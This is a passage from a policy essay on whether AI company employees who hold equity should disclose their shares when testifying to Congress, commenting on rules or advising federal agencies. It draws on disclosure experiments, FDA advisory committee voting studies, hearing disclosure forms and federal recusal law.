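Disclosure did the least harm when it came from a third party without the adviser's knowledge. Even then, 43 percent of choosers took the worse lottery, about the same as with no disclosure in the first experiment, which used similar prizes. This form of disclosure apparently avoided the harm of the other forms but didn't protect choosers. Letting choosers reconsider without the adviser present helped more. In another version of the experiment, 88 percent of the choosers whose advisers had disclosed a conflict and recommended B took it while the adviser watched. The figure fell to 50 percent after the adviser left and choosers could change their minds.

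Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that people can feel pressure to follow advice after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, because they worry that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation of dishonesty. The evidence comes from three experiments built on medical scenarios and a field experiment with money at stake.

These pressures probably matter little at a legislative hearing. Legislators vote weeks or months later, without the witness present, and some like opposing chief executives in public. The pressures more plausibly matter on an advisory committee whose members work together for years. After a colleague from an AI company discloses a stake, a member may find it harder to object to that colleague's advice, since the objection would seem to be about the stake.

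Disclosing an interest can make a speaker seem more knowledgeable. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that blog readers who saw a disclosure thought the blogger more expert and more persuasive, though less so when they stopped to think about it. "Co-founder and major shareholder" could easily have this effect on a committee, because founders usually know a lot about their companies. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, reviews these effects and argues for policies that resolve conflicts instead of only disclosing them.

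### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

In all of these experiments, the adviser could not avoid the conflict. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could refuse it, and disclosure worked much better.

Sah and Loewenstein had advisers help advisees estimate how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in. Advisers saw the whole grid and learned the exact number, while advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if their estimate was within ten of the total. In the baseline condition, 97 advisers had a conflict of interest they could not avoid, because they were paid more if the advisee guessed too high. Disclosure again left advisees worse off. Advisers who had to disclose the conflict overstated the number by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who did not, and only 13 percent of their advisees guessed correctly, compared with 27.5 percent of the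 other advisees.

They then offered another 101 advisers a choice between earning $5 if the advisee was accurate and accepting a conflict of interest, which paid $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 dots too high. Sixty-three percent accepted the conflict when nobody would find out, compared with 33 percent when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 percent. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average, and most gave ethical reasons for refusing.

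A larger version with 248 university alumni as advisers produced the same pattern. Without disclosure, 39 percent accepted the conflict, compared with 16 percent under mandatory disclosure and 24 percent under voluntary disclosure. In the voluntary group, all the advisers who refused the conflict disclosed that they had none. Just over half of those who accepted it also disclosed, some because they expected advisees to infer a conflict from silence. Sah and Loewenstein told advisees whenever an adviser declined to disclose, so voluntary disclosure should work less well where nobody notices that a disclosure is missing.

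In the larger experiment, advisers who accepted a conflict of interest and had to disclose it overstated by 146 dots on average, almost the same as the 144 dots for those who could keep it hidden. Disclosure helped advisees because it led some advisers to give up the conflict, so its value depends on how easily an adviser can do that.

A founder with $20 billion of Anthropic stock, or an employee whose shares are still locked up, is more like the 97 advisers who had no choice. But an academic offered shares for consulting can ask for a fee instead or decline both, and a company can send a witness who owns no stock, if it has one. The volunteers gave up only a dollar or two by refusing, though, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would give up $5 million to have nothing to declare.

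### Doctors reading industry-funded trials

*When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) describes a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues that tested how doctors respond to information about who paid for a drug trial. In the experiment, 269 physicians read summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. The rigor and funding of the trials varied at random. Each summary listed a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, as the funder, or listed no funder.

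Doctors in a study by Kesselheim and colleagues could tell good trials from bad ones. But whatever the trial's quality, they were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one, according to Medical Xpress (2012). The researchers found this worrying because they thought a trial's methods should determine how much doctors believe it.

Their view fits the principle that a stake matters less when listeners can check the claim. But doctors can't check everything from a summary. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that companies have withheld data, left unfavorable results unpublished and hired ghostwriters, none of which readers can see on the page. Some discount is therefore rational, but nobody knows how large it should be. Because an invented drug has no true effect to compare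 with doctors' judgments, as the coin jars had a true value to compare with guesses, the experiment measures how much doctors discounted but can't show whether they discounted too much.

In the industry-funded version, the lead author also had a financial tie to the company, as NEJM Clinician notes. The doctors may have reacted to the company's funding, the author's own tie, or both.

Other experiments on doctors have given different results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomized trial among French general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing either one had a large effect on their confidence. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized trial among Dutch psychiatrists, found no effect of disclosing industry funding, even though psychiatrists tend to criticize the industry when asked. By contrast, in *Knowledge of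 ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, 50 hospital clinicians rated a fictional study of an antidepressant about 31 percent less credible when they learned of several conflicts at once. One of those conflicts was ghostwriting, which most readers would regard as misconduct.

The same kind of information can thus halve an expert's willingness to act or leave it unchanged. An honest shareholder who discloses a stake can't predict how people will react, and a regulator can't assume that disclosure will lead them to discount the shareholder's views by roughly the right amount.

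### Votes on drug committees

Unlike the experiments, the FDA's advisory committees involve real experts making recommendations that matter. Outside scientists hear evidence about a drug and vote in public on questions such as whether the agency should approve it. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest.

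The researchers could compare votes at 76 meetings about particular drugs. At the meetings where members disagreed and some had conflicts, members with any conflict were 10 percent more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 17 percent. Removing everyone with a conflict would usually have made the vote less favorable to the drug, typically by three votes, but would not have reversed the result at any of the meetings.

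The voting patterns don't fit simple financial self-interest. Members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 20 percent more likely to vote for the drug, although approval might well have hurt the competitor. For members with ties to the maker itself, Lurie and colleagues had only 11 usable meetings, and the estimate was too imprecise to show an effect in either direction. Perhaps scientists who work with drug companies are friendlier to new drugs, either because the work changes their outlook or because companies hire people who already share it. If so, making them sell their shares would not change many votes.

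*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 1,379 committee members. The Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), whose journal published the study, reports that the sample included almost 16,000 votes from about 380 meetings over 15 years. Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's maker tended to vote in its favor. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such bias. A person with one corporate tie has a clear interest in one outcome, whereas someone with several has gains and losses that partly cancel out. Someone with many clients also depends less on any one of them.

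By this measure, most AI company employees have the worse kind of tie, because their wealth depends heavily on a single company. A DeepMind researcher's indirect stake in Anthropic is probably too small to offset much of their loyalty to Google.

Neither study settles whether owning shares affects votes differently from receiving consulting fees. Lurie and colleagues found that investments made up 30 percent of the conflicts that committee members disclosed in detail and 19 percent of those that voting consultants disclosed, while consulting made up 34 and 51 percent, respectively. But when they analyzed the votes, they sorted conflicts by company, not by type. Pham-Kanter's main result concerns how many firms a member had ties to, not whether the member owned stock.

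Researchers also disagree about how much this matters in practice. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports a study that found little effect on vote outcomes. Individual members could still be biased, because a small shift in votes rarely changes a committee's decision unless the vote is close. In 2005, for example, a committee considered whether three painkillers should stay on the market. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56 percent among members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three.

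All of these studies compare people who chose to have financial ties with people who chose not to. A scientist who admires a company's drugs is more likely to consult for it, and would probably have voted for them anyway. Comparing members at the same meeting removes differences between drugs, but it can't separate the money's effect on a member's opinion from the opinion the member already had.

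### Speakers and commenters with financial backers

Members of the public who speak at FDA committee hearings are a closer match for company witnesses. Lurie and colleagues counted 771 of these speakers and found that at least 37 percent had a financial conflict, a higher rate than among committee members. Nearly nine in ten of the conflicts the speakers disclosed involved the company whose product was under review. Speakers usually named the company, but only six gave a dollar value. Prasad cites a later count at hearings on cancer drugs, where 31 of 103 speakers reported ties to companies seeking approval. Neither count shows whether the speakers changed any votes.

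Many of these ties belong to organizations. Patient groups disclosed an organizational conflict in 44 appearances, and 32 of those involved funding from a company that the hearing could affect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, argue that the FDA has policed the conflicts of its scientific members but paid less attention to committee members from advocacy groups funded by drug companies.

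In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues matched corporate foundations' grants to nonprofits with comments on US federal rules filed between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When recent grant recipients commented alongside the company, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to what the company had written.

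Companies may give to groups that already agree with them, and a grant can pay for the staff time to write a comment without changing anyone's opinion. In either case, an agency is misled if it treats the company's comment and the group's comment as independent. For AI policy, this means that giving shares to charity can create a new interested commenter even as it reduces the donor's own interest.

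### Applying the evidence to AI policy

No published survey or experiment appears to isolate the effect of equity on how AI company staff testify or how much audiences believe them. The effect on audiences would be fairly cheap to test. Researchers could show legislative staff the same testimony on a licensing bill and vary only whether the speaker is described as owning no shares, owning $5 million in shares, or owning $5 million in shares and having pledged to donate them.

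The drug committee voting records are an imperfect guide to AI company staff because they exclude company employees and large investors. Lurie and colleagues left drug company employees out of their analysis, and the FDA at the time automatically barred anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. A 1 percent change in the value of a $5 million Anthropic stake is $50,000, half that limit. The records therefore describe part-time advisers with modest interests, and the small bias found among them may not stay small for a full-time employee with most of their wealth in one stock.

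Listeners' difficulty in correcting for bias probably carries over to legislatures. Estimators in the coin experiment learned the true values in the last three rounds, but their earnings did not improve. Legislators get much worse feedback. If they reject a licensing bill on a shareholder's advice, they never see what would have happened had they passed it. But they have staff and can call opposing witnesses, while each estimator heard from one adviser and had seconds to look at the jar.

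The effect of disclosing an equity stake depends on what the audience already assumes. Disclosure should barely change how a committee sees Dario Amodei, whose wealth is well known, but it should matter much more for a researcher or former employee whom the committee took to be neutral.

Estimators also learned the direction of the bias from the laboratory notes, which stated that the adviser earned more if the guess was high. An ordinary disclosure of AI shares, such as "I own shares in Anthropic," doesn't include this, so a legislator has to work out whether a licensing law would raise or lower the shares' value. The disclosure would be more useful if the witness added which outcome they expect to raise that value, although legislators would need to discount that answer too.

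## What hearings, comment dockets and registers require people to disclose

An Anthropic researcher with $5 million in company stock can testify to either house of Congress, comment on a proposed rule and help lobby for a bill without having to publicly disclose the shares. Congress wrote most of its disclosure rules to cover other interests, such as federal grants, foreign governments and campaign money.

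### The House form

Witnesses from outside government who appear before a US House committee must file a short disclosure under the House's Truth in Testimony rule. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) describes the current requirements. Witnesses must attach a résumé and list any federal grants, federal contracts or money from foreign governments related to the hearing's subject that they or the organization they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also disclose whether they are a fiduciary of any organization with an interest in that subject. The rule doesn't cover personal shareholdings.

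A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another's interest, and the rule gives directors, officers, advisers and resident agents as examples. The House added the question about fiduciaries in January 2021 (Responsible Statecraft, 2021), and it is the closest the rule comes to covering equity. But owning shares in a company doesn't make someone its fiduciary. Dario Amodei would have to name Anthropic because he runs it, but he could leave out his $20 billion holding. A researcher with 60,000 shares and no fiduciary position would have nothing to report.

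Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, filed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025) for a December hearing on cybersecurity. He named Anthropic as the organization he represented and answered "N/A" to the fiduciary question. He reported no relevant federal or foreign money, but volunteered that Anthropic had unpaid agreements to let American and British government institutes test its models. The committee did not learn from the form whether Graham owned any shares.

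Witnesses also decide for themselves what relates to the hearing. Graham described his subject as AI-enabled cyber threats and a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic had disrupted. He didn't list Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, announced in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million. Leaving it out is defensible, since the agreement covered national security work in general, but another witness might have included it.

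Witnesses can also leave out their employer's funding if the committee invites them to testify as individuals, according to *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* reports that 90 of 137 think-tank witnesses at the House Foreign Affairs Committee since 2021 used this exception. Asking witnesses about their personal shares would avoid this problem, because they own the shares in whatever capacity they testify.

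The exception comes up at AI hearings too. Ramzanali (2025) filled in the Energy and Commerce Committee's version of the form, *Witness Disclosure Requirement*. He gave his title as director of AI and technology policy, listed "self" as the entity he represented and wrote "N/A" under grants and contracts. His answers don't name an employer, so a reader has to look at the attached résumé. A former OpenAI or Anthropic employee could properly fill in the form the same way, and the résumé would show the old job but not whether the person had kept shares in the company.

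Even the existing rule is weakly enforced. Committees are supposed to publish the forms 24 hours before the witness appears, but they may wait until the day after. POGO looked for forms from 2016 to 2018 and found none for about 10 percent of outside witnesses at Foreign Affairs, 26 percent at Appropriations and 77 percent at Armed Services, which admitted that it had not posted everything it received. The only penalty witnesses risked was criticism from a member on the House floor. These figures predate the 2021 changes, but Responsible Statecraft still found no real enforcement several years later. It cited a proposal to let the House Ethics Committee bar violators from testifying again.

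A witness's written answers can still matter after the hearing. When federal prosecutors charged a Korea specialist in 2024 with acting as an unregistered foreign agent, they cited her answers on the House form. Adding a question about shares would create a similar record, which journalists could compare with a company's filings or the witness's later statements.

The House wouldn't need to amend its rule to ask witnesses about equity, because committees may add stricter requirements of their own. The Congressional Research Service gives examples. The Natural Resources Committee asks witnesses about lawsuits involving the federal government, and Foreign Affairs asks about foreign money they are still negotiating. Armed Services asks about funding from military contractors, and one think-tank expert on drones listed Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics. Energy and Commerce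 could ask AI witnesses about their shares in the same way.

Changing the rule for the whole House is harder. In 2021, Representative Jim Banks proposed requiring witnesses to list their employers' foreign government donors even when testifying as individuals (Axios, *First look*, 2021). The proposal had 40 co-sponsors, including Mike Johnson, who later became speaker, but the rule still covers only the witness and "an entity represented by the witness".

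### Senate committees

The Senate has no equivalent form. Most committees require witnesses to submit written testimony at least a day in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), and committees seldom put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation. Senators learn about a witness's shares only if the witness mentions them or somebody asks.

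Senate committee rules printed in the Congressional Record (2025) require financial details from people the president nominates to office. The Agriculture Committee requires an ordinary witness to file a written statement, while a nominee must also list assets and liabilities, which the public can normally inspect. Another committee makes nominees swear to a public financial disclosure report and confirm, within the five days before the hearing, that nothing has changed. It makes sense to ask more of nominees, because they will exercise public power and witnesses only give advice, but that hardly justifies asking witnesses nothing about their finances.

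A senator can ask a witness about equity the witness hasn't disclosed. When a senator asked Altman in 2023, he said he had no equity in OpenAI. But many committees give each senator only about five minutes with a witness, and a question about money uses up some of that time. Senators can send written questions afterward instead, but the answers come too late to help anyone judge the testimony as they hear it.

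### California

California's legislature has considered major AI bills, including SB 1047 and SB 53. At a typical committee hearing, a few main witnesses on each side speak for a couple of minutes each. Other people then give their name, organization and position on the bill. Committee staff publish an analysis that lists the organizations for and against the bill, but it doesn't show what an opposing company's witness would gain from defeating it.

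The state's own officials face much stricter rules. Many must file a public statement of economic interests (Form 700), which lists relevant investments worth $2,000 or more in broad value bands. An official may therefore have to report $3,000 of stock in an AI company, even though a witness advising that official on how to regulate the company need not disclose a $3 million stake in it.

The campaign for SB 1047 produced a dispute over this kind of interest. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political affiliate co-sponsored the bill, and he had a stake in Gray Swan, a startup that sells tools for testing the safety of AI systems. Critics argued in July 2024 that the bill would bring the startup customers, and Hendrycks said he would give up the stake. His case also shows that people who campaign for regulation can own shares that would benefit from it, and a disclosure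 question limited to employees of large AI developers would not have covered him.

### Comment dockets

People who comment on a proposed federal rule generally don't have to disclose who funds them or what they own. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs federal rulemaking, requires agencies to consider relevant comments but doesn't require commenters to reveal their interests. Many agencies accept anonymous comments through Regulations.gov. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in 2025, more than 10,000 people and organizations responded. Officials could recognize the interests of respondents such as OpenAI and Anthropic from their names, but they would have had no easy way to tell whether a private individual who praised open models owned a startup built on them.

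In September 2013, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed stricter limits on silica dust, which causes lung disease in construction workers and others who cut stone or concrete. OSHA asked, but did not require, anyone who submitted scientific or technical research to disclose who had paid for it and whether any party with an interest in the rule had reviewed the findings before publication. The request also covered financial relationships between the researchers and interested organizations, such as consulting agreements or work as an expert witness.

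Republican senators, including Lamar Alexander, objected that the request could discourage people from commenting. They also worried that OSHA would judge submissions by who had funded them. OSHA's defenders replied that scientific journals had long asked authors for the same information, and that the agency would consider every submission whether or not the commenter answered.

The senators' concern about prejudice was reasonable, since agency staff might mark down rigorous industry-funded research as the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment did. But staff can't tell from a study's methods which other studies its funder held back. Agencies must answer significant comments, so an agency that ignored good evidence because of its source would risk losing in court. This makes disclosure safer in rulemaking than at a hearing, where legislators can dismiss a witness without explaining why.

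OSHA's request covered research but not opinions. An agency seeking evidence on what AI audits cost could make the same request and add equity to the list of financial relationships. It would then learn whether the researcher behind a cost estimate owned shares in a company facing audits. Commenters who only argued against audits would still not have to disclose anything, but officials can usually assess an argument without knowing who made it.

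### Lobbying registers and securities filings

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that lobby the federal government above a spending threshold to register and file quarterly reports. The reports list the company's lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and an estimate of total spending. A citizen can learn from them that Anthropic or OpenAI lobbied on chip exports, and who did the work.

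An AI company's lobbying reports don't include its lobbyists' shares in the company, even though a senator's vote could change the value of those shares. The law does require disclosure of other financial ties. A company must identify any foreign entity that owns at least 20 percent of it, and individual lobbyists must report campaign contributions once they give a candidate or committee $200 in a six-month period.

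Many influential staff never appear in the register. An employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and, over three months, spend at least 20 percent of their working time for the company on lobbying. Testimony at a public hearing and comments in a public docket don't count as lobbying contacts. A safety researcher could testify several times a year and brief officials occasionally without having to register.

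Securities law requires listed companies to publish some personal shareholdings in an annual ownership table. The table covers only directors, owners of more than 5 percent of a class of voting stock, the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other highest-paid executive officers. Directors and senior officers must also report most trades within two business days and indicate whether they made them under a preset trading plan. A committee that heard from Amodei could therefore check whether he had sold shares the week before.

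The definition of a senior officer includes people with a "policy-making function", which means setting the company's own policy, not influencing the government's. A head of public policy doesn't meet the definition unless they also help run the company, and ordinary researchers almost never meet it.

The table shows what outsiders could learn about three people with shares in the same listed AI company.

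| Route | Founder who is also a director | Researcher with $5 million in shares | Former employee who kept shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| House hearing | Directorship, but not the holding | Employer | Former employer, from the résumé |
| Senate or California hearing | What the witness volunteers or a legislator asks | The same | The same |
| Comment docket | What the commenter volunteers | The same | The same |
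| Lobbying register | Employer and issues, if a registered lobbyist | The same | Nothing about the former employer |
| Securities filings | Size of the holding and most trades | Nothing | Nothing |

Outsiders can learn most about the founder, whose interest they could have guessed anyway, and least about the former employee.

### Three written statements to Congress

With so few requirements, committees rely largely on what witnesses choose to disclose. Three people with ties to leading AI companies submitted statements to Congress in 2025, and each described those ties differently.

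In *Statement for the Record*, Chhabra (2025) identified himself to a Senate subcommittee as Anthropic's head of national security and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. He called Anthropic the world's fourth most valuable private company and cited an article that put its value at $183 billion, but did not say whether he owned equity in it. He also criticized the Biden administration for acting too slowly to protect America's lead in AI, without mentioning that he had worked on technology policy in that White House.

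Chhabra did write about the company's interests, telling senators that Anthropic had put national security ahead of near-term profit when it cut off customers owned by Chinese companies. He asked Congress to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry. The lost sales make Anthropic's concern more believable, but Anthropic had already given them up, so a law would mainly reduce its competitors' sales. Tighter controls on chip exports, his main request, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. These proposals could be good policy, and Chhabra may have held the same views before he joined the company. But if he owned Anthropic shares, a senator who knew that would have seen that his main proposals could raise their value.

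In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) identified himself as OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive and told a Senate committee that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be". He described the $500 billion Stargate data center project and argued that AI would need far more chips, energy and supercomputers. He wrote nothing about his personal holdings in OpenAI or elsewhere.

Altman's investments in other companies mattered more than his lack of OpenAI equity. He had invested in Helion, which is trying to build fusion power plants, and in Oklo, which is developing small nuclear reactors. Both could benefit from government support for powering data centers. A listener who remembered that he had no OpenAI equity might have wrongly concluded that he had no personal stake in the policies he was recommending. A useful disclosure has to cover any company that the testimony could affect,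 not just the witness's employer.

Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board during the 2023 dispute in which Altman was briefly removed. In her written statement to a House subcommittee in May 2025, published by CSET, her research center at Georgetown University, she introduced herself as an AI policy researcher and noted that she had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She left out the board seat when she summarized the statement aloud, according to the House transcript. She included it again in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026).

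OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit and said that its independent directors held no equity, but readers could easily assume that Toner's board seat came with shares, because directors of most technology companies receive them. Her tie to the company could more plausibly have made her critical of its management than protective of its value. Readers can't tell which from a list of past positions, so witnesses without shares have good reason to say so.

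### A model disclosure

Witnesses could supply most of the missing information in a few sentences. An imaginary Anthropic employee might write:

> I work for Anthropic and hold stock options and restricted stock units worth between $5 million and $25 million at the closing price on December 4, 2026. About half have vested, and I would forfeit the rest if I left. I have pledged to give a third of the total to charity, but the pledge is not binding. I own no other shares that this bill would noticeably affect. I expect the bill to lower the value of my Anthropic shares. The company reviewed this statement, and my contract bars me from revealing confidential information.

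The value band comes from the public financial disclosure form that senior federal officials file. It keeps the exact figure private while still showing whether the stake would change the witness's life. The date matters because stakes in AI companies can grow quickly. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between the figure Chhabra cited and the November 2026 listing, so a disclosure from his hearing would have been badly out of date a year later.

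The vesting details show the committee how much the witness could lose by angering the employer. The line about the pledge lets legislators see whether the witness has completed a gift or only intends to make one. The witness's forecast of how the bill would affect the shares may be wrong or self-serving, but opponents can dispute it, which they can't do with a bare statement like "I own shares in Anthropic".

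Restrictions on speech matter most for former employees. Some companies have used agreements that forbid departing staff to criticize them, and a witness bound by one may give a committee an accurate but incomplete account. If the agreement is confidential, the witness may be able to write only that there are questions they can't answer. That would at least prompt the committee to ask the company to release the witness from the agreement.

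Privacy is the most serious objection to disclosing the value of a person's equity. A hearing record stays online for years, and publishing that a named engineer has a $10 million stake could attract thieves, extortionists and unwanted requests for money. Some people would decline to testify, and companies might then send more executives and lobbyists, whose holdings or interests are already known. Committees would hear less from the technical staff who can best explain how the systems work.

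Committees could reduce this risk and still require disclosure by publishing only that a stake exceeds $1 million and letting members see the narrower band in confidence. The House rule already allows committees to remove details from a witness's statement to protect privacy or security. Witnesses who testify voluntarily to influence a law have a weaker claim to keep their holdings secret than those who are subpoenaed.

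Disclosing equity is much more useful for researchers than for chief executives, because an employee with no shares and one with $25 million in shares may have the same title. Others would argue that disclosure is pointless because everyone knows a company witness has an interest in the company. That is persuasive for chief executives, but it also assumes that the witness's interest is the same as the company's, which may not be true of someone about to sell their shares.

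Disclosure can also backfire. In several experiments, advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. The harm was smallest when the information came from a third party, so committee staff could collect witnesses' answers and include them in the members' briefing instead of having witnesses read them aloud. Staff should first ask former employees and technical experts, whose shares a committee is least likely to know about.

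## Recusal and waivers on US advisory bodies

An AI company employee who testifies to Congress doesn't have to mention owning shares. If the same person joins a federal advisory committee, giving advice that affects those shares may be a crime. The rules that apply depend mainly on how the agency appoints the person.

### Independent experts and industry representatives

Many outsiders who advise federal agencies serve under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which covers committees with at least one member from outside the federal government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) describes two ways to appoint such a member. A special government employee is a temporary federal official, paid or unpaid, who works no more than 130 days in any 365-day period and must give the government their own best judgment. A representative member isn't a government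 employee and speaks for an outside organization or a recognizable group, such as an industry or a labor union.

Agencies review special government employees for conflicts of interest, but not representatives. The Commerce Department's *Designation of Federal Advisory Committees SGEs* (2017), a guidance sheet, lists the practical differences. Special government employees file a confidential financial disclosure form, attend an ethics briefing and can't be registered lobbyists. Representatives file nothing about their finances and may be lobbyists. Their main obligation is to avoid misusing government resources or their place on the committee.

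Suppose an agency wants an Anthropic engineer who holds $5 million in company shares to advise it on testing AI models. If it appoints the engineer to represent AI developers, the engineer can help draft a testing rule for those developers and vote on it without disclosing the shares to the agency. If it appoints the engineer as a special government employee, the engineer would have to report the shares to an ethics official and normally stay out of the discussion.

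The lighter treatment of representatives is partly reasonable. Everyone knows which group they represent, and the law requires a fair balance of viewpoints, so other members can answer them. But a member's status as a representative reveals only the group's interest. An engineer who represents all AI developers while owning Anthropic shares has a financial reason to favor rules that hurt smaller developers, whom the engineer is also supposed to represent.

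Agencies have also used the "representative" label to avoid conflict-of-interest reviews. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies had appointed advisers as representatives when they wanted the advisers' individual expertise.

### When giving advice is a crime

The federal statute 18 U.S.C. 208 bars executive branch officials, including special government employees, from taking part in certain matters in which they know they have a financial interest. It doesn't cover representative members or people who testify to Congress. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains the statute's terms with examples.

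The restriction applies only if the official participates "personally and substantially". Giving advice is enough, even if somebody else makes the decision. Drafting one important paragraph of a recommendation could therefore count, even if the committee later dropped it. Minor administrative help doesn't count. In one of the examples, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating may still tell the investigators how many staff they can hire.

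The statute applies only to a "particular matter", which means one focused on specific people or companies, or on a distinct and identifiable class of them. A regulation for meatpacking plants qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer in the country does not. A broad health care reform bill doesn't qualify either, although work on a section of it that limits prescription drug prices does.

The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's finances. This requires a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss, but the amount is irrelevant. An effect that comes only through the general economy doesn't count.

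Section 208 covers an official's own financial interests and those of a spouse, minor child or general partner. It also covers the interests of any organization where the official is an employee, officer, director or trustee, and of anyone with whom the official is negotiating about a job. Anthropic's financial interests are therefore attributed to an Anthropic employee on an advisory body, even one who owns no shares. The statute does not cover the interests of adult children or unmarried partners, so a researcher whose live-in partner owned $10 million of OpenAI stock would not violate it by advising on OpenAI. A separate ethics rule on impartiality could still require the researcher to step aside.

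A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five if it was willful. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from a database of federal cases, lists two in fiscal year 2026. Compliance depends largely on officials reporting their holdings and on ethics staff noticing conflicts.

### Exemptions for small holdings and for salaries

Officials can ignore some small holdings. The limits in the Code of Federal Regulations combine what the official, a spouse and minor children own:

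| Kind of matter | Most the family can own |
|---|---|
| A contract, case or other matter in which the company is a party | $15,000 across the affected companies |
| A matter between other parties that also affects the company | $25,000 across all affected companies |
| A rule or policy for a whole class of companies | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all those affected |

The Office of Government Ethics, which writes these rules, raised the first limit from $5,000 in 2002 (*Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*). All three limits are tiny by the standards of AI companies. At Anthropic's closing price on December 4, 2026, $25,000 bought 272 shares, and a $5 million stake is 200 times that amount. A rise in the share price can also push a holding over the limit without the owner doing anything. Anthropic's 11 percent rise that day would have turned an exempt $23,000 stake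 into one of about $25,500. Once officials know they are over the limit, they must stop work on the matter, sell the excess or get a waiver.

The exemptions apply only to publicly traded securities. An adviser with $1,000 of OpenAI stock gets no exemption while the company is private, even though an adviser with $20,000 of stock in a publicly traded AI company could help write the same industry-wide rule. The definition of a security includes common stock but doesn't mention options or restricted stock units, so those seem not to qualify either. Holdings in diversified mutual funds are exempt at any size. An official with $2 million in a broad index fund can advise on rules for Google, even though the fund owns shares in Google's parent company.

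Special government employees on advisory committees get another exemption, which covers a salary from their employer but not stock in it. They may advise on a rule that affects their employer, as long as it affects the employer only as one of a class. For example, a drug company chemist may help develop standards for AIDS vaccine trials while the company is working on such a vaccine. But an engineer with $20,000 of stock in a missile contractor can't use the exemption to advise on missile designs that the contractor might build, and needs a waiver or one of the small-holding exemptions.

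This distinction fits the earlier point that shares can bias people more than a salary does. It also means a company hoping to place someone on a committee should look for an employee without shares, though few AI companies have many such employees.

Even an employee without shares might have trouble qualifying for the exemption if the class is very small. A related exemption covers officials on leave from universities, but the regulations deny it for a jet propulsion grant program that only two or three universities could realistically win. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and a testing rule might affect one of them so differently from the others that its employees could not claim to be affected merely as part of a class.

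### One employee and three requests for advice

Suppose an Anthropic employee with $5 million in vested, publicly traded shares joins an advisory committee as a special government employee and has no waiver. The committee asks for advice on a $200 million government contract with Anthropic, a testing rule for frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models), and a national AI strategy. The financial effects in the table are illustrative.

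| Subject | Must the employee recuse? | What if they owned no shares? | Possible effect on the $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with Anthropic | Yes | Still yes, because of the employer's interest | At most about $900 |
| Testing rule for frontier developers | Yes | Usually no | $50,000, if it moves the share price 1 percent |
| National AI strategy | Usually no | Usually no | $250,000, if it moves the share price 5 percent |

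The contract is the easiest case legally because Anthropic is a party to it. But even if all $200 million were profit, it would add less than 0.02 percent to the value of a company worth $1.1 trillion. The employee would gain about $900, although winning one contract can lead to bigger ones. The rule against helping to award a contract to your own employer makes sense even if you own no shares, but it does little to address the conflict of interest that equity creates.

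The testing rule could affect the shares much more, so recusal makes more sense here. The committee would also lose more expertise, because someone who has run safety tests at a leading company knows which ones work and how long they take. It could recover some of that knowledge by inviting a company engineer to answer questions and then leave before members deliberate. The committee would get facts that others can check, and the engineer would have no say in the recommendation.

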